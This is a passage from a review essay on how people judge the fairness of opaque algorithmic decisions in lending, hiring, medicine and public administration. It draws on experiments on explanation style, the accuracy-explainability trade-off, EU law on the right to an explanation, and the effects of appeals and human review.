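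Others accept a decision without an explanation because they would learn nothing useful from one. A patient can do little with an account of how software read a brain scan, but a rejected job candidate who learns why can take a course. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that people may also doubt that they could understand a medical explanation. Maria could use an explanation, since she could pay off some debt or ask for a smaller loan. This reason also depends on the decision being right. One juror thought explanations of kidney matches were relevant only to cases that go wrong, but a patient without an explanation may never find out that her match went wrong.

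Trust can also take the place of understanding. Van der Veer and colleagues point out that patients already rely on doctors to decide for them, so they are used to relying on an expert. Jurors who accepted an unexplained kidney match still expected a doctor to deliver the news and answer questions. In the deployer experiment, people who generally trusted automated systems were more likely to choose accuracy over transparency, while people who enjoy exploring technology leaned towards transparency. But the evidence on trust in institutions is thin, because neither study measured how much people trusted a particular hospital, court or bank. The deployer experiment measured trust in technology, and only after people had chosen a system, so their choice may have influenced their answers.

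People may also accept an opaque process because they gain from it. The best example is Yelp, a website for reviews of local businesses, which uses an algorithm to move reviews it classifies as unreliable off a business's main page. In *User Attitudes towards Algorithmic Opacity and Transparency in Online Reviewing Platforms*, Eslami, Vaccaro and colleagues (2019) found that logged-in users still saw their own filtered reviews in the usual place, as if everyone could read them. Only three of the 15 users they interviewed knew about the filter.

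The researchers also read 458 posts by 242 people on Yelp's forums. Of the 150 users whose overall position they classified, 69 only attacked the algorithm, 61 only defended it and 20 did both. Members of Yelp's "elite" programme, whose reviews are rarely filtered and who are invited to parties with free food, tended to defend it (a correlation of 0.59). Business owners, who said that the filter hid good reviews and cost them income, tended to attack it (−0.23). This resembles the effect of outcome favorability in experiments, but the correlations cannot show that personal gain or loss caused these views. Active users may understand the filter better, and people who hated it may have left the site.

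Yelp's algorithm was opaque mainly because the company kept its workings secret. Four users defended this secrecy because they thought people who knew the rules would write fake reviews to fit them, while 19 objected. Nobody defended Yelp's decision to hide the filter's existence, and 24 objected. These users were more willing to accept not understanding the filter than not knowing it existed.

Secrecy also made people suspicious. Some business owners believed that Yelp hid their good reviews because they had refused to buy advertising. The process may well have been fairer than it looked, since courts dismissed the lawsuits and earlier research found no significant difference between advertisers and other businesses in the ratings of their filtered reviews.

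Some of these reasons justify acceptance better than others. Accuracy is a good reason if someone has tested it, and trust is a good reason if the institution deserves it. A free dinner may explain why an elite reviewer defends the filter, but it gives a restaurant owner no reason to agree with her.

### Whether tested reliability is enough

The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case for putting accuracy before explanation in 2019. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) sets out his argument before replying to it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century although its mechanism remains uncertain. London argues that patients care more that a treatment works than that their doctor can explain why. Because a less accurate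 system misses more diagnoses, he calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice" unless they bring some benefit that makes up for those errors.

Other defenders of opaque systems add that human minds are opaque too. People often misunderstand their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. A loan officer might refuse Maria because he dislikes her manner, yet sincerely believe he did it because of her debts. These defenders conclude that demanding more transparency from software would be a double standard.

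Buijsman (2026) writes in *Accuracy is not all you need!* that, under such arguments, a procedure is just if it produces the right result often enough. The philosopher John Rawls described criminal trials similarly, as a procedure that can convict an innocent person but that we accept because it usually separates the guilty from the innocent. Durán and Jongsma (2021) would want experts to confirm that the inputs make sense, in addition to a high test score. This rules out software that predicts criminality from faces, however well it scores. Krishnan (2020) argues that people can find even discrimination without an explanation, by comparing results between groups.

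The comparison with aspirin is less helpful than it seems, because aspirin was accepted for helping patients, whereas developers often test a model by comparing its predictions with known answers. The equivalent test for a diagnostic system would be whether patients do better when their doctors use it. Hatherley and colleagues' main reply is similar. Doctors have to interpret a system's output and decide what to do, and they may ignore a system they cannot understand.

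A simple calculation with invented figures shows when this would matter. If doctors follow a system as often when it is wrong as when it is right, the accuracy of their final decisions is

(share of cases where they follow the system × its accuracy) + (share where they don't × their own accuracy).

Suppose doctors alone are right 80% of the time. If they follow an opaque system with 95% accuracy in 60% of cases, they reach

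(0.60 × 95%) + (0.40 × 80%) = 89%.

If they follow an understandable system with 90% accuracy in 95% of cases, they reach

(0.95 × 90%) + (0.05 × 80%) = 89.5%.

Doctors are more accurate with the less accurate system, by half a percentage point. But if they followed the opaque system in 70% of cases, their accuracy would reach 90.5%, and they would do better with that system. London and his critics therefore disagree partly about something that experiments could settle.

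The experiments that Buijsman collects show how easily people can lose the benefit of an accurate system. In a 2023 study by Schemmer and colleagues, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with advice from a system that was right 86% of the time. They got 53.9% right, while people without advice got 55.5%, because they usually kept their own answer when the system disagreed. People can also rely on a system too much. Dell'Acqua (2022) asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 candidates. Recruiters with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they made less effort.

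These results show that a more accurate system does not guarantee better decisions, but they do not show that explanations would help. Buijsman acknowledges that common types of explanation have done little to improve people's decisions. He blames the explanations, which often leave people no better at predicting what a system will do. He also points to a few experiments in which explanations designed for checking a particular task reduced excessive reliance on the system. He is therefore partly arguing for better explanations than most systems can give.

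Buijsman also argues that explanations help people correct mistakes after a decision. For Maria's bank, those corrections would have to make up for a large difference in accuracy. Among 1,000 applicants, the explainable system in the opening example makes 150 mistakes and the opaque one makes 50. If half of the 150 are wrongful refusals and half are wrongful approvals, 75 mistakes would remain even if explanations helped every wrongly refused applicant get the loan, because people wrongly given a loan seldom complain. The explainable system could still be the better choice if explanations helped the bank find and fix the system's fault in the long run, or if a wrongful refusal does more harm than a wrongful approval.

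Some objections would apply even if the opaque system made better decisions in every respect. Kate Vredenburgh (2022) argues that people have a claim to informed self-advocacy, meaning the ability to plan around the rules that govern them and to challenge mistakes. If Maria doesn't know what the bank counts, she cannot prepare for her next application or challenge the decision on this one. Lazar's argument about legitimacy also rests on the power that institutions hold, not on how often they are right. Someone who cares only about results has no reason to accept these arguments, so Buijsman also tries to answer the defenders of accuracy with arguments about results.

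He concludes that organisations can use opaque AI if a person can explain the final decision without referring to the AI. One health insurer's system automatically pays claims that score highly and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without AI. Everyone whose claim is refused can then get a reason from the person who refused it. A bank could treat loan applications the same way. But the opaque system would still decide who faces a human assessor. Maria could get a clear and honest reason for her refusal while a colleague with the same debts got his loan automatically, and nobody could explain why the system had treated them differently.

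### Whether people have to choose

All of this assumes a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, which the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called a myth in 2019. Hatherley and colleagues report her argument that simple models can perform about as well as neural networks when the data consist of meaningful categories, such as income or blood pressure. Simple models can even be more accurate, because researchers who understand a model can see what is wrong with the data and improve the next version. Rudin thinks that developers who assume the trade-off exists often never try to build an understandable model.

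Buijsman cites four studies that failed to find a clear trade-off, including Bell and colleagues' (2022) study of models for public policy. Van der Veer and colleagues also acknowledge that their juries assumed a trade-off that doesn't always exist. The votes still show what people would do if they had to choose, but they apply only to decisions where the trade-off exists.

Rudin's argument is strongest for data like loan applications. Medical images are harder, although she and Joanna Radin point to understandable image-recognition models that lose little accuracy. If she is right, the trade-off is weakest in some of the areas where people are least willing to accept it, such as lending and hiring. Before telling Maria that its model is too complex to explain, a bank would have to show that a simpler one does worse.

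Rudin and London put the burden of proof on different people. Rudin wants developers to show that no understandable model is as accurate before they use an opaque one for important decisions, while London wants anyone who prefers a less accurate model to show what patients gain in return. The two demands conflict only when the opaque model is more accurate.

Organisations can also use complexity as an excuse. Nussberger and colleagues describe a case in which hospital administrators got Covid-19 vaccines ahead of frontline health workers. The officials in charge blamed a "very complex algorithm", which turned out to be a fairly simple formula that people had written by hand.

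### What the law requires

The law often entitles people to an explanation, whether or not they would accept a decision without one. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit, so a bank there could not simply send Maria the first of the six letters in the table.

European data protection law requires "meaningful information", which is less specific, but a dispute over a phone contract has clarified the requirement. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after Dun & Bradstreet automatically assessed the customer's credit. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of its judgment in Case C-203/22, explains that the company responsible must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. The customer must be able to understand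 which personal data it used and how.

The court added that handing over an algorithm is not enough, because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible. It suggested telling people how far different data would have changed the result, a form of counterfactual explanation. A company could hardly meet this standard by saying that its model is too complicated to explain, but it may not need to trace every calculation either. If the company says an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

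The European Union's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Under Article 86, which Prighter reproduces in *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, the person can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The organisation can provide these without explaining the system's inner workings, much as Buijsman proposes.

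The right to an explanation in Article 86 covers uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and parts of criminal justice. It doesn't cover most diagnostic software, which falls under the Act's product-safety rules instead. This roughly matches the preferences of the British jurors, and van der Veer and colleagues concluded from the jurors' votes that rules on explanation should vary with the field.

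It is unclear whether people can use this right yet. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. Six days before that date, an amending regulation came into force that postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk systems. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* identifies the postponed rules as Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on this reading it has applied since August 2026. But Section 1 of Chapter III contains the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. A company could argue that no system counts as high-risk until those rules apply, so people cannot use the right yet.

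## How the complexity, content and form of an explanation change reactions

A company that has to explain its decisions still has to choose what to tell people and how. If Maria takes the bank's letter badly, it may have told her too much or told her the wrong things. Most experiments can't separate the two because the longer explanation also includes new information, as when Kizilcec added the raw grades. In a few that come closer, researchers kept the decision or advice the same and changed how complex the algorithm looked, whether the text described the process or justified it, or how they presented the information.

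### When an algorithm looks too simple

Business researchers in Cologne built a tool to help a large equipment manufacturer decide which spare parts to stock. The company showed its planners how the tool worked, expecting them to follow its advice more closely. The planners liked the openness, but nobody knew whether it changed what they did. *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency* (Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues, 2021) describes two experiments on the question.

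In the first study, 541 students chose which of 15 parts to pack for a bicycle repair in each of 15 rounds, without exceeding a weight limit. All of them got advice from an algorithm that followed a simple rule. It divided each part's chance of being needed by its weight, then picked the parts with the highest ratios until the bag was full. For these problems, the rule always gave the best answer. Students who didn't know the rule followed the advice in 77% of rounds, compared with 69% for students who had read an explanation of it. Those who knew the rule also rated the algorithm as less competent (5.3 against 5.7 out of 7) and less reliable (4.6 against 5.0). Yet when the researchers asked 450 students in the same class, about 95% said they would want to know how such an algorithm worked.

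In *Keep It Mystic?*, Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues (2020) found a similar result with a forecasting rule. The rule was again the best available, and explaining it helped people understand it, but they then valued its advice less, used it less and made worse forecasts.

The second experiment in the 2021 paper tested whether simplicity was the cause. On Mechanical Turk, 509 people looked at charts of past demand for ten products and forecast the next figure for each. They then saw an algorithm's forecasts, which were the same for everyone, and could revise their own. They earned more if their final forecasts were accurate. One group learned only that the forecasts came from an algorithm. Another learned that the algorithm took the average of the last ten periods. A third read that it was a neural network trained on 100,000 similar demand histories, and saw the calculations needed to reproduce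 a forecast.

The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (first forecast − final forecast) / (first forecast − advice).

Someone who starts at 900 units, sees advice of 1,000 and settles on 950 gives the advice a weight of 50%.

| | No explanation | Explained as an average | Explained as a neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) | 3.65 | 6.36 | 4.64 |
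| Expected value of the advice (1 to 7) | 5.57 | 4.90 | 5.47 |
| Weight on advice | 49.3% | 36.5% | 55.6% |
| Average error of final forecast (units) | 111 | 135 | 107 |

People who read about the average understood the algorithm best and used it least, and their forecasts were 21% further off than those of people who had no explanation. The algorithm's error was only 66 units, so all three groups would have done better to copy it. Reading about the neural network increased the use of advice by about six points (p = 0.019). The reason for this increase is unclear. The researchers had expected a sophisticated method to impress people, but this group did not expect the advice to be more valuable than the group with no explanation did.

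Haubitz and colleagues also asked the two informed groups whether the algorithm was as complex as the task required, from 1 (much less than appropriate) through 4 (appropriate) to 7 (much more than appropriate). Below 4, each point lower was associated with about 15 percentage points less weight on the advice. Above 4, the weight barely changed. Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues (2022) call this pattern a plateau curve in the published version of the study, *The risk of algorithm transparency*. People's opinion of the algorithm mattered more than which algorithm they had read about. Even people who read about the neural network gave its advice less weight if they thought it too simple.

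Unlike the upside-down U, the plateau curve does not fall at the complicated end. The explanation of the neural network was much harder to follow than that of the average, but it did no harm. This result and the jargon in Kizilcec's most successful text both count against the idea that difficult explanations put people off.

The curve is less certain than the difference between the groups. Haubitz and colleagues randomly assigned the explanations, but they couldn't assign whether people found the algorithm too simple, and they asked about this only after the final forecasts. Someone who had ignored the advice might call the algorithm too simple to justify that decision. Some participants may also have had a sensible reason to doubt an average. If you think you see demand rising in the chart, you know that an average of past figures will lag behind it, but you can't tell whether a neural network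 would. The demand in this experiment had no trend, but it is easy to see one in ten random points. The participants were also unusually careful readers, since the researchers turned away 626 people who failed the comprehension questions at the first attempt.

Haubitz and colleagues studied how much forecasters used an algorithm's advice, which is different from how fair they thought it was, and left the role of fairness to future research. The forecasters could ignore the algorithm and were not refused anything, whereas Maria cannot ignore her refusal. A simple rule might seem fairer to her, because she can check it and see that it would treat her colleague the same way. There is a hint that simplicity can count against decisions about people too. For *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues interviewed 19 people in Britain about automated refusals.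 One suggested that the company should ask applicants more questions or make its algorithm more complicated. Others complained that the system left out information such as an illness that might explain an unpaid loan.

### Describing a process or justifying it

In the 2017 experiment on virtual job interviewers, students read process information and justification together. In 2021, Langer and colleagues separated the two. They asked 124 German students to imagine applying for a job, gave each one of four texts, and then showed them a video of an automated interview. In the video, the applicant became too nervous to answer a question, and the virtual interviewer noticed and tried to calm her.

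One group read the process information, which listed what the program could do, such as analysing eye movement, gestures and vocal pitch. A second group read the justification, which gave reasons for using the program, for example that it could infer personality traits, which would help to judge whether a candidate suited the job. A third group read both, and a fourth read only that a virtual character would conduct the interview.

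| What students read | Fairness (1 to 5) | Privacy concerns (1 to 7) | Emotional creepiness (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.72 | 4.38 | 3.37 |
| Process information | 2.31 | 5.07 | 4.08 |
| Justification | 3.00 | 4.49 | 3.00 |
| Both | 2.81 | 4.85 | 3.83 |

Averaged over the groups, a justification raised perceived fairness by 0.39 points. Process information lowered it by 0.30 points, though this effect was not quite statistically significant. It also clearly made the interview seem creepier and raised more privacy concerns. Text length cannot explain this pattern. The list with only the justification and the list with only the process information were about equally long, with five or six points each, but they produced the highest and lowest fairness ratings, while the longest text came in between.

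Students who read both lists gave the interview the lowest average transparency rating of the four groups, although the differences were not significant. The group that read neither list rated fairness about as high as the other three groups taken together, and none of the texts made the employer significantly more attractive than saying nothing did.

However, the two lists differed in more than the type of information they gave. The process information described close surveillance, while the justification included reassurances that the program treats applicants kindly and that, according to studies, applicants prefer a virtual character in automated interviews. Students may have objected to software watching their eyes, and might not have minded a description of a less intrusive process. Langer and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Newman and colleagues in which information about the features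 that software analyses also lowered perceived fairness, but that study was about job interviews too. Maria's bank would be describing a model trained on old loans, which is less likely to unsettle people. The benefit of justification is also uncertain because each group had only 31 students. It was significant for fairness, but not in an overall test across all the ratings (p = 0.09).

Political scientists have made a similar comparison for decisions by people. A school board, for example, can open its meetings to the public, or it can meet in private and explain its decision afterwards. De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2011) call the first "fishbowl transparency" and the second "transparency in rationale" in *Does transparency generate legitimacy?* They gave people descriptions of decisions in schools and asked how willing they were to accept the way the decision had been made. People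 were more willing when they learned the reasoning. A careful explanation after a closed meeting increased acceptance as much as full openness did, unless the open meeting showed people arguing respectfully and rationally, which increased acceptance more.

This makes sense if people judge what they see. Watching a board trade favours would give them a reason to object that they wouldn't get from a written rationale. The same reasoning suggests that showing people an algorithm's process helps less than showing them a good meeting, because there is no respectful discussion to watch. Even if a bank published every calculation its model makes, Maria would not see anyone take her side of the argument seriously.

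*Magic Wand or Pandoras Box?*, Jenny de Fine Licht's 2014 dissertation, reached a similar conclusion from five experiments. Justifications alone could do at least as much for perceived legitimacy as more demanding forms of openness. But openness could also reduce perceived legitimacy, especially in decisions about life and death. The IBM Center for The Business of Government (2014) describes one of de Fine Licht's experiments, with more than 1,000 participants, which found that the effects of transparency differed between policy areas. Perhaps an open discussion of which patients will get an expensive treatment makes people think about those who won't. If so, the British jurors who saw little use for explanations of kidney matches may have missed some information but also avoided thinking about the patients who lost out.

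These experiments measured acceptance and perceived legitimacy, not perceived fairness. The decisions also came from human authorities and affected whole groups, so nobody was learning why their own request had been turned down. The results are still useful alongside the interview experiment, because people facing quite different decisions responded better to reasons than to a view of the process. In the experiment by Schoeffer and colleagues, people looking at decisions on others' loan applications had also wanted reasons, asking why the system used certain factors and not others.

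### The same refusal in four styles

Binns and colleagues studied four styles of explanation: the influence of each input, counterfactuals (which they call "sensitivity"), a similar case, and statistics about demographic groups. Dodge and colleagues later used the same four styles for predictions about crime. Binns and colleagues wrote stories about people who had received bad news from a computer, such as a refused loan or a frozen bank account. One story was about Sarah, a driver who did not qualify for the cheapest car insurance. In the version with a similar case, the insurer told her about Claire, a slightly older customer with similar habits, who had an accident the following year.

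In the first of two online experiments, 325 people each saw either one style of explanation or no explanation for all 12 stories. The style made little difference. It significantly affected how fair people thought the process was only for loans, and that result was barely significant (p = 0.046) and could easily be chance, given how many comparisons the researchers made. The style also affected whether people thought the factors were appropriate. The reported tests compare the four styles with one another, so they don't show whether any style did better than no explanation.

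In the other experiment, 65 people read about someone whom four lenders or four insurers had turned down, each with a different style of explanation. This time the style affected how fair people thought the process was, for both loans and insurance, and how appropriate they thought the factors were. The similar-case style was rated worst, especially compared with the counterfactual. Each style had about 65 readers in both experiments, so a larger sample does not explain the clearer result. Binns and colleagues suggest that people who see the same style repeatedly stop noticing it and pay attention to the story, while people who see several styles side by side notice the differences.

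In the interviews, several people objected to the similar case because they thought it wrong to hold another person's failure against an applicant whose circumstances might be different. The complaint in the paper's title was about group statistics, which one participant said gave an applicant nothing to act on. Counterfactuals did suggest changes, such as earning £2,000 more or borrowing less, but they seemed fair only when the person had the power to make the change. One participant also found the exact cut-offs "mean" because she could not see why they were so specific.

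Binns and colleagues interviewed people about a case in which a computer picked passengers to lose their seats on an overbooked flight. Almost everyone thought this very unfair, so the researchers left the case out of their online experiments. None of the four explanation styles made much difference to the interviewees' view.

In the first online experiment, people's ratings of how fair the process was correlated at 0.60 with their ratings of whether the factors were appropriate, but at only 0.40 with how well they said they understood the process. Knowing how a decision was made seems to matter less than approving of the factors used, although the correlations can't show which judgement came first.

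Most applicants are like the first group. Maria gets one letter from one bank, and she is more likely to think about the refusal than about how it was explained. She would be like the second group if she applied to several lenders. If a bank asked a focus group to compare four draft letters, it would see large differences that most of its customers would never notice.

### Understanding more without trusting more

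Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested more elaborate displays in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*. They invented 100 applicants to a master's programme, labelled each one from "strong reject" to "strong accept", and trained a simple model on the results. The model multiplied each of 15 attributes by a weight and added them up. They then asked 199 people on Mechanical Turk to work out how the model made decisions.

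A white-box display showed the model's inner workings as a bar chart, in which coloured segments for the attributes added up to the verdict. A black-box display showed only an applicant's details and the verdict. Each display had a static version, in which people browsed fixed profiles, and an interactive version, in which they could change details such as a test score and see whether the verdict changed. A control group saw only a list of the attributes.

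The researchers tested understanding with 12 questions that had right answers. Some were about attributes with hidden names, such as "Unnamed Attribute 1", so that people couldn't guess the answers from what they already knew, for example that better grades help an applicant. Each figure below is the control group's average plus the estimated effect of the display.

| Display | Correct answers (of 12) | Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) | Minutes spent | Trust (1 to 7) |
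|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of attributes | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Static black-box | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| Static white-box | 6.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 4.7 |
| Interactive black-box | 6.9 | 5.3 | 10.0 | 4.7 |
| Interactive white-box | 7.5 | 5.4 | 11.9 | 4.5 |

People who could change the inputs answered about two more questions correctly, and people who could see inside the model answered about one more. Cheng and colleagues write that all four displays significantly improved understanding, but in their regression the static black-box display did not significantly improve it. People took about five minutes longer with the interactive displays than with the static ones. Education and technical skill did not change how much the displays helped. Even with the best display, people got more than a third of the questions wrong, although the model only added up weights and participants could earn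 up to $3 for correct answers.

Trust hardly changed, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest gain of about half a point from any one display. The group that understood the model best trusted it no more than the group that had only a list, so it is hard to argue that understanding produces trust.

The participants' comments suggest a reason. Many objected to letting a machine decide at all, because they thought it would miss exceptional cases or because they wanted to persuade an admissions officer in person. A better bar chart doesn't address either objection. Some also distrusted the model because of the hidden attributes, which the researchers needed for the quiz and showed to every group. This may have lowered trust in every group and limited how much the displays could raise it.

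A more recent but much smaller experiment seems to contradict this. Sunny (2025) reports in *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* that trust in a simulated loan system averaged 4.22 out of 5 with interactive explanations and 2.98 with none. But only 15 people took part, divided among four kinds of explanation, so each average comes from about four people. The experiment by Cheng and colleagues is much better evidence because it had about 40 people per display, though it is older and concerned admissions.

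### Leaving the reader to ask for more

Designers can avoid choosing one length for everybody by layering an explanation, so that the reader first gets a short answer and can then ask for more detail. Maria's letter might begin with the refusal, its main cause (her debt payments) and the smaller loan she could have had. One link could lead to the full list of factors and a way to correct them, and another to a description of the model and its error rates.

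Aaron Springer and Steve Whittaker have argued for this approach, which they call progressive disclosure. One reason for it comes from their 2018 experiment, in which people wrote about an emotional experience and an algorithm predicted their mood from the text. According to Haubitz and colleagues, more transparency made the algorithm seem less accurate, even when its prediction matched what people expected. People who are content with a result may therefore be better off without details they didn't want, and those who are puzzled can look them up.

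Work from 2025 and 2026 offers some indirect support for letting people choose how much explanation they get. On the dating site studied by Sun and colleagues, the explanation length that worked best depended on whether people were surprised by their number of matches. A site that can't know who will be surprised could let users choose the length. With the pancake-making robot, short explanations led to more trust, but people sometimes preferred the full ones. Layered explanations would give them both. In *Trust in Transparency*, which reports interviews about a loan system, Sunny (2025) quotes a participant who asked whether they could ask the system questions. This is only an illustration, because the seven participants were Sunny's friends and neighbours or people they knew.

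None of these studies compared a layered explanation with the same information on a single page and measured perceived fairness. The closest evidence comes from the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, where interactive displays also let people choose what to find out, and the benefit was better understanding.

Such a comparison is also easy to get wrong. Suppose a bank sends 1,000 refused customers a short letter with a link to more details. The 100 who follow the link rate the decision's fairness at 2.5 out of 7 on average, and the 900 who don't rate it at 3.2. Angry customers may have been more likely to click, so the bank can't conclude that the details made the decision seem less fair. To find out, it would have to include the link in a random half of its letters and compare everyone in the two halves, including those who never clicked.

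Layered explanations also make it easier to hide information. If the bank counted Maria's postcode against her and mentioned this only on the third page, she would probably never find out. She might even feel that she understood the decision better because a full account was available.

### Advice for people who write explanations

The best-supported advice is to give a reason specific to the person's case, either the cause of the decision or a change that would have reversed it (a counterfactual). Such reasons did well in the German experiment on public authorities, as did counterfactuals in the experiment on hiring recommendations. People who could compare styles preferred a counterfactual to a description of a similar person's case. But nearly all of these people were judging someone else's result, and an applicant may be less impressed to learn that a higher income would have changed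 her own.

An explanation of how a system works should also say why it is right to use it. The evidence for this is limited, and comes mainly from one small experiment on job interviews and from research on human authorities that measured legitimacy. The questions people asked about the loan system are also consistent with it. A justification won't help much if the factor it defends is indefensible. If the writer can't think of a good reason to count an applicant's postcode, for example, the bank should probably stop counting it.

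Haubitz and colleagues advise managers to be careful about revealing how simple algorithms work. That may be reasonable for a stock-control tool, where secrecy would only leave planners curious, but it is bad advice for decisions about people, who may need to know the rule to spot a mistake. It could also tempt organisations to make simple rules sound complicated, as officials did when they blamed a "very complex algorithm" for the order of Covid-19 vaccinations. A more honest response to the plateau curve would be to explain why a simple rule suits the task and how well it has worked. The forecasters in Cologne's experiment never learned that the average was the best method available, or how accurate it had been, so nobody knows how many would have changed their minds if they had.

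People understand a system better when they can change its inputs than when they are given more to read, as long as they have ten minutes to spare. An organisation that pays for an interactive display to win trust will probably be disappointed. Layered explanations cost little to produce and do little harm if the first layer contains the main reason, but the case for them still rests more on common sense than on experiments. Drafts are best compared by showing each one to a separate group of people, ideally people who have recently been refused something themselves.

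## Whether people want an explanation or a chance to contest

Maria still has no loan, however well the bank words its letter. She may ask for the reasons just because she wants to know them. But she may also want the bank to correct a mistake, make an exception or have a person look at her case, and explaining the decision does none of these things.

In *A cold, technical decision-maker*, Woodruff, Anderson and colleagues (2020) report on three-hour workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States. Participants discussed imaginary systems for stroke diagnosis, hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. Many wanted an explanation they could use, for example to spot wrong data, prepare an appeal, expose discrimination or improve their credit score. Others wanted one for its own sake. One American would accept any result but wanted somebody to explain how the system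 had reached it.

Woodruff and colleagues conclude that appeals and other safeguards can often meet the goals behind a request for an explanation. Their workshops show what people want from an explanation, but not how common each goal is or whether an appeal makes a decision seem fairer.

### Kim's refused loan

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested explanations and appeals separately. They analysed the answers of 267 people from Prolific. Each person read about Kim, a bank customer who applies for a loan online and gets a refusal by email a few hours later. The researchers varied four parts of the story, making 24 versions (2 × 2 × 3 × 2), and randomly assigned each participant to one.

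- **Explanation:** Everyone saw the ten items the bank had asked for, such as income and credit score. Half also saw how much each item had counted and three changes that would have reversed the decision, such as asking for 5% less.
- **Human oversight:** Either the system decided alone, or a bank employee made the final decision whenever the system had low confidence in its own.
- **Appeal:** Kim could not ask for a review, could object and send new information to the same system, or could have a person decide again using the information already supplied.
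- **Stakes:** The loan was for a house or a holiday.

Explanations raised informational fairness, and the chance to appeal raised procedural fairness. The researchers measured the size of each effect as partial eta squared, which is

variation due to the factor / (variation due to the factor + unexplained variation).

The effect size was 0.22 for explanations and 0.14 for appeals, and researchers usually call 0.14 or more large. Human oversight had no detectable effect on procedural fairness (below 0.01), with a Bayes factor of about seven in favour of no effect.

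Participants also rated how fair the process was overall. Each extra point of procedural fairness was associated with 0.87 more points of overall fairness, compared with 0.27 for informational fairness. An appeal might therefore do more for a bank's reputation than a letter, but Yurrita and colleagues did not report the direct effect of either one on overall fairness.

The result for appeals is weaker than it looks. One of the seven statements on the procedural scale was about whether Kim could get the decision corrected, and the appeal affected ratings of that statement far more than ratings of the others. On a scale from −3 to 3, ratings of Kim's voice in the process rose from −1.84 without an appeal to −0.81 or −0.65 with one, so people still thought Kim had little say. The comparison group also read that Kim could not ask for a review because the bank wanted to save time, which probably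 sounds worse than saying nothing about appeals. In a 2020 study by Vaccaro and colleagues, which Yurrita and colleagues cite, none of the appeal designs made decisions seem fairer.

In their comments, 115 of the 133 people who saw no explanation asked for details of how the bank had used Kim's information. Of the 134 who saw one, 70 praised its detail and 51 wanted to know more about the process and the system, for example whether its programmers had built in a bias. But 23 warned that more information could be harder to understand, especially for people who know little about AI. This may be less of a worry, since in the ratings the explanation seemed to help those people the most.

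### How much the human does

Many participants wanted more human involvement in Kim's case, even when the story already included an employee. Oddly, including the employee made no difference to their ratings. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, found that people do care about human involvement. They asked 1,598 Americans on Mechanical Turk to rate, from 1 to 7, how fairly public authorities decide where to send police, which pupils to admit to a school and where to settle refugees. Each person read about the same division of labour in all three settings.

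| Who decides | Policing | School admission | Refugees | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human alone | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.89 |
| A human who sees the algorithm's assessment and always makes their own | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 |
| A human who usually relies on the algorithm | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 4.84 |
| The algorithm alone | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.64 |

People thought the fairest procedure was the one in which the human and the algorithm both did the most work, partly because they expected it to be the most accurate. They thought the algorithm alone was the least fair, although they did not expect it to be significantly less accurate than a human alone. In policing, however, they thought an officer deciding alone was no fairer than the algorithm alone.

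Kim's bank employee, who sees only the uncertain cases, most resembles the official who usually relies on the algorithm. That official scored only 0.20 points higher than the algorithm alone, or about 0.13 standard deviations. A rough calculation suggests that a study the size of Yurrita and colleagues', with its strict significance threshold, would miss a difference this small more than 90% of the time. The results of the two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

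Another difference is that Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's officials always had the final say, even when they rarely used it, whereas participants in the loan study could not tell whether anyone at the bank had looked at Kim's application. The loan study's procedural scale also included questions about consistency and bias, and some people trust software more than a bank clerk to be consistent and unbiased. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked a single question about fairness, so their participants could give consistency and bias as little weight as they liked.

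Another difference is that everyone in the loan study knew the bank had refused Kim, while Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants judged the procedures without knowing any results. A human check may look less valuable once it has failed to help. But people can still prefer a human decision-maker when they know the result was bad. In two experiments in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022), all the participants knew that the decision had gone against a man called John, and they still rated a human decision-maker as fairer than an algorithm, by 0.47 points out of 7 in one and 0.58 in the other.

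More recent evidence suggests that it matters whether a human has the final say. For *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), the two research teams jointly tested 7,651 people. A human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final authority seemed as fair as a human working alone, even when the review was minimal. Among Black liberals, however, the review closed only part of the gap in perceived fairness between algorithms and humans. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) also found that people viewed joint decisions much like human ones.

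The result may still matter to people when the decision is about them. In the 2020 experiment on Amazon's Masters qualification, workers judged a decision about themselves, and having a human check every decision made no detectable difference to perceived fairness.

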